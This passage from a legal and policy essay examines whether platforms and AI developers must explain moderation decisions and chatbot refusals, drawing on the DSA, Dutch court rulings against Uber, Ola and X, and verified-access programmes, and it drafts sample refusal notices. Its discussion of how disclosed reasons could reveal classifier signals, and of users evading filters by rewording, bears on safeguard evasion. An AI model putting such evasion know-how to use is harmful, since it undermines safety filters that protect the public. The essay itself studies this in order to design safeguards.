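The trigger for such a duty would also be hard to define. Deleting a post removes all of it, but a model can refuse part of a request, for example by answering most of a question and leaving out the microgram figures. If only an outright refusal required reasons, a company could avoid the duty by training its model to give vague answers. If every omission required reasons, the duty would cover almost every answer, because nearly all answers leave something out. A workable law would have to target deliberate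 omissions, which outsiders would struggle to identify.

Lawmakers could extend the whole DSA to chatbots or write a separate rule for refusals. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), by Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, favours applying the DSA or a regime based on it. AI companies would accept duties to manage risks and, in exchange, receive the protection from liability that hosts have for their users' content. That protection might make companies more willing to let chatbots answer medical questions. But it could also make it harder for someone who took a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice to sue, which is a lot to give up for better explanations of refusals. A separate rule could improve those explanations without giving companies that protection.

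Any duty would also need enforcement. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a September 2025 test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers through OpenAI's form for EU users. The test was small and did not cover refusals, but OpenAI had set up the form to comply with the DSA.

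## Giving some reasons and withholding others

A company that owes someone a reason doesn't have to reveal everything behind its decision. It can divide what it discloses by layer, audience, time or severity of harm, so that the nurse learns enough to reply without the dealer learning much he can use.

### Four ways to divide disclosure

Dividing by layer means giving the user the rule and the reason it applied to their case, while keeping the detection signal secret. This protects the signal only if the facts that broke the rule differ from the features that triggered the classifier, and often they are the same. If a platform tells the nurse that it objected to her amounts in micrograms, it also reveals that amounts beside a drug name can trigger the classifier. When the facts and features do differ, the platform has a worse problem, because a notice that hides the signal may have to leave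 out the real reason for the removal, such as a photograph of pills.

If a platform divides disclosure by audience, the user gets the case reason, an independent reviewer sees the signal, a regulator can inspect the whole system, and the public gets totals. The nurse depends on a reviewer who knows more about her case than she does. If the classifier marked her down for having a new account, she could explain that she opened it for her clinic that week, but nobody will ask her. In 2009, in a terrorism case that relied on secret evidence, the House of Lords ruled that a person under a control order must learn enough about the allegations to instruct his lawyers, even if the evidence itself stays secret. A reviewer could likewise tell the nurse that the age of her account counted against her, without saying how much.

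A platform can also publish signals after it stops using them. Researchers could then check old decisions for bias, and spammers would learn about a filter that no longer exists. But an explanation that arrives after six months may reach the nurse just as her right to complain expires. The platform also decides when to retire a signal, so it can postpone disclosure indefinitely by keeping the signal in use.

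A company could divide removals by severity, fully explaining those for nudity or off-topic posts and saying much less about those for weapons or child abuse. But the classifier that may have wrongly flagged a post also assigns its category, so someone wrongly flagged for child abuse would get little explanation for a very damaging accusation. A company that dislikes explaining its decisions would also have a reason to define the severe categories broadly.

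### How courts have treated the evasion argument

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decision to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber gave three of the drivers no details of what they had supposedly done. Uber argued that its anti-fraud processes were trade secrets and that sharing information about them could help people evade them and give competitors an advantage.

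The court ruled for those three drivers. Uber said two employees had reviewed the software's findings, but it could not show how they had influenced the outcome. It also had not argued that refusing all information was necessary and proportionate. The remaining driver lost. Uber had told this driver what conduct it objected to and had interviewed them before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really taken part in the decision.

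The court ruled the same day on Ola, another ride-hailing company. Its drivers sought access to data and were not challenging a dismissal. They wanted to know about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how Ola allocated rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Ola also invoked trade secrets. The court found that argument disproportionate and ordered Ola to give meaningful information about how it used the scores and profiles, TaxiPoint reported.

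In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch case note on these rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that a company must disclose the factors behind an automated decision and their relative weight "at an aggregated level". The court considered this limit enough to protect trade secrets. Uber might, for example, have to tell a driver that cancelled trips counted more than unusual routes, but not how many cancellations trigger an investigation. Metikoš criticises the court for applying this right only to fully automated decisions, since software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes.

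These rulings are good evidence that a company can't justify complete silence by mentioning fraud, but poor evidence on whether explanations help fraudsters, because the court did not have to determine how further disclosure affects fraud. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court imposed a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequately informing them, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human review.

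The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set out a procedure for such disputes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the customer who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score suggested that she had very good credit, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford the contract. The agency claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more, and Austrian law generally denied people access to data if disclosure would endanger such a secret.

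The Court held that a company must hand over the material it claims is secret to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. A country cannot settle the matter in advance with a general exclusion like Austria's. The Court also held that sending someone a complex formula doesn't count as an explanation, because it isn't intelligible enough. It suggested that the company could, for example, tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

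That suggestion suits credit decisions better than content moderation, because a customer can pay off the debts that lowered her score, while a dealer can avoid detection just by deleting the word that exposed him.

### The log of Danny Mekić's account

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has since applied this kind of review to a moderation system. In October 2023 X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist, after its software flagged a post about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. X kept his posts out of search results and the feeds of people who did not follow him. He learned of the restriction from other users. X first replied with a form email pointing him to its Help Center, and its representative did not identify the post and concede that it had broken no rule until January 2024.

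X argued that three messages it had sent Mekić together met its duty under Article 17. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) disagreed, because none of them explained how to seek redress and the first did not disclose that X had restricted him. X also argued that sending such notices would be disproportionate because of the number of posts it handles. The court replied that the law places heavier duties on large platforms. Leerssen (2024) writes in *The DSA’s first shadow banning case* that, to his knowledge, this is the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 and the first award of damages under the DSA, in a case where Mekić had asked for $1.87.

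The argument about evasion came up in a separate case over Mekić's personal data. A court ordered X to explain the automated decision and to disclose his "reputation scores", the labels on his account and its entries in Guano, an internal log of moderation actions. The penalty for non-compliance was €4,000 a day, according to Pinsent Masons. X released the log with large parts blacked out, and he received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

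X told the appeal court that bad actors could exploit such logs. In an expert opinion for the case (*Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG*), the legal scholars Irion, Leerssen and Metikos responded that the log recorded the results of moderation and not the logic behind it, and that nobody would be surprised to learn that X looks for the term "child pornography". They also expected that many bad actors would be unwilling to identify themselves to X to request a log. They added that Article 17 already entitles users to much of the same information, with only narrow exceptions, such as the one for spam.

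One of their figures also supports X's case. To show that the log had little to do with crime, they pointed out that in six months X took about 4.5 million actions in the Netherlands under its own terms and only 1,506 under the law. About 97% of those 4.5 million actions concerned platform manipulation and spam, and spammers are the people most likely to gain from comparing thousands of logs, if they can get them.

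In April 2026 the court read the full log itself and considered each kind of entry separately. The table follows the summary in ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026):

| What X had blacked out | Could X keep it secret? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for adult content | No | X could not explain how showing them to this user would help anyone evade its systems |
| Spam-filter labels | No | There were only a few, and some were out of date |
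| Advertising labels | No | They showed a level of reliability but not how the system worked |
| Account-security data | No | They added little to what Mekić already knew |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes | Bots could exploit knowledge of how fast X reacts, and the date was enough for him |
| Employees' names | Yes | They were other people's personal data, and he did not want them |

Irion and her co-authors had classed dates and times as everyday information that trade-secret law does not protect, but the court found a real risk in the exact times on different grounds. This supports reading a log one entry at a time, because a detail that looks trivial to everyone else may be useful to an adversarial user.

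The ruling came two and a half years after the restriction, so few people could rely on this route. It also concerned one mistaken flag on one account. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, van Bruggen (2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice, told parliament that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances, but that the outcome depended on the facts of this case. A court might well let X withhold more from someone who had had fifty accounts suspended for spam. Irion and colleagues accept that systematic violations could justify a partial refusal.

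### Redacted reports and vetted researchers

Some laws specify what each audience may see, so that nobody has to sue. Under the DSA, the largest platforms must publish their risk assessments and audit reports. Article 42(5) lets them cut information that is confidential, or whose publication would seriously weaken the security of the service, would undermine public security or could harm users. They must then send the complete reports to the European Commission and their national regulator, with their reasons for the cuts.

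Under Article 40, regulators can make a large platform explain the design and logic of its algorithms, and researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data to study systemic risks. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must suggest another way to provide the data.

A vetted researcher could compare overdose warnings with drug advertisements that the nurse's platform removed, and publish an error rate without revealing the threshold. But she could not order the platform to restore any of the warnings. She would also have to belong to a research organisation, which rules out most of the harm-reduction groups whose posts are removed.

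Rules on AI developers' safety documents differ in who sees the unredacted version. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without defeating their purpose, and keep the full text for five years. Under the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers give their full safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. They publish summaries where these are needed to address systemic risks, and may omit anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

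The European arrangement guards better against dishonest redaction, because an official receives the missing text without having to ask for it. Under California's redaction rule, that text can stay unread in the company's files. Neither gives an explanation to someone whose question a model has refused. But a developer could use the same method to publish how often its biology filter blocks harmless questions, redacting the examples and marking where it removed text.

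### When silence reveals the suspicion

Banks have to give reasons to some customers and withhold them from others. Under British rules that took effect in April 2026 for new contracts, a bank that ends a customer's contract must normally give 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. But under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff can commit the crime of tipping off if they reveal that the bank has reported a customer for suspected money laundering and this is likely to harm an investigation. The duty to explain therefore doesn't apply where an explanation would be unlawful.

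Customers can learn to interpret silence, which weakens this exception. Suppose a bank closes 100 accounts and has reported five of the customers to the authorities. If it explains the other 95 closures, anyone who receives no explanation can be sure that the bank has reported her. If it also leaves 45 of those 95 closures unexplained, a customer who receives no explanation has only a 10% chance of having been reported. The five suspects learn much less, but the bank also denies explanations to 45 customers it did not report.

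A Dutch case about the online bank Bunq raised the related question of how much a customer may learn about such a decision. The customer wanted all the personal data behind the blocking and unblocking of an account, and the logic of any automated decision. Irion and colleagues distinguish this request from Mekić's request for a log of results, and concede that the risk of evasion generally grows as people ask for more detail about how a company decided.

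Explaining a moderation decision is usually only loosely comparable to tipping off a suspect. A money launderer may not know that anyone suspects him, but a dealer whose post has been removed knows that the platform noticed it. The comparison is closer if the platform has reported the dealer to the police and left his account open while they investigate. It is also useful for designing notices about dangerous subjects. If a company explains most refusals but says nothing to the people it suspects, they will infer from its silence that they are under suspicion. The company would do better to send the same notice to everyone whose request falls under the same sensitive policy.

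### Verified access instead of an explanation

AI developers can also check who is asking before answering. OpenAI's 2025 safety documentation for GPT-5 described a programme that gave vetted life-science customers a less restricted version of the model. In February 2026 the company launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity use its models for defensive work with fewer interruptions. Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program that spring for people who do work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

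Verified access helps someone who qualifies more than a reason would. If a developer ran a similar programme for clinicians, the nurse could prove that she holds a licence and get her figures, while the dealer would learn nothing about the filter. Verification also makes it harder for banned users to return under another name. Irion and colleagues expected bad actors to avoid identifying themselves when requesting data, and that expectation is at least as plausible here.

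One objection to verified access is that it favours people with credentials. Many people who warn drug users about a bad batch are volunteers or former users, and they may know more about the local supply than a hospital. A security researcher without an employer or a biologist at a small university abroad can have equally good reasons to ask. Some people with credentials will also avoid an identity check because their question concerns their own drug use. If verified professionals get answers and everyone else gets a one-line reply, the company will also hear fewer complaints from the people best able to make them.

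Credentials are also weak evidence of good intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check of his qualifications. A developer therefore still has to monitor verified users and limit what each can do. It also has to tell applicants why it rejected them, or they will face the same lack of explanation when they apply for access as they did when their requests were refused.

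Verifying professional credentials works best when everyone is also given a reason. A notice can state what the model left out and how professionals can get it, so that people without credentials at least know what to look for elsewhere.

### Two refusals

The divisions can be combined, and the right combination depends on the subject. Suppose one user is the nurse, who asks how fast opioid tolerance falls and at what dose of fentanyl the danger begins. Another asks which changes would make a dangerous virus spread more easily between people. The developer could divide its reasons like this:

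| Who learns | Dose question | Virus request |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The rule, the part refused and what the model can still answer | The rule |
| An independent reviewer | The question, the reasoning trace and any classifier score | The same, under strict confidentiality |
| Regulators and vetted researchers | Error rates and a sample of refusals | Error rates, and a sample they can read only on a secure system |
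| The public | Totals, error rates and retired signals | Totals and error rates |

The nurse would receive an answer with a reason in it:

> Opioid tolerance can fall within days of stopping, so an amount that someone survived before can kill them now. I have left out the dose at which the danger begins because our drug policy doesn't allow me to give amounts of fentanyl that a reader could use to decide how much to take. I made this decision myself, and no separate filter blocked your question. I can help you write a warning without figures, including when to give naloxone and call an ambulance. If you are a clinician, you can apply for verified access. You can also ask a person to review this decision.

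She now knows which part of the answer is missing, and she can finish most of her warning tonight. A dealer who sent the same question would learn little from the notice beyond what he could already see from the missing amount, as long as the developer left any score out of it.

The other user would receive a notice that reveals much less:

> We can't help with this request because it falls under our policy on dangerous pathogens. Everyone whose request we block under this policy gets this notice, and we don't say which part of a request led to the block. Getting it doesn't mean we suspect you of anything. If your work requires this information, your institution can apply for verified access. If you think we made a mistake, you can ask for a review by a specialist who can see the full record. Every six months we publish the number of these reviews and how many found a mistake.

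This notice names the policy because the subject of the request already reveals it. It leaves out the case reason, which could confirm that a particular change to the virus would work. For the same reason, the developer should not publish the signals even after retiring them. A list of dangerous mutations is still dangerous after the developer stops using it, whereas a spam filter's old link limit is useless to a spammer once the limit changes.

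This caution disadvantages an honest student, because she won't learn from the notice how to rephrase a harmless question. Identical wording also doesn't prevent trial and error, so the developer would also have to limit repeated attempts.

Some people will receive the wrong notice. If a biology classifier mistook the nurse's question about fentanyl for a request about a toxic weapon, she would get the second notice and learn almost nothing. The specialist who reviews her case therefore needs to be able to change its category, as well as confirm or lift the block. Once the specialist had moved her question to the drug policy, the developer could send her the first notice, with its partial answer.
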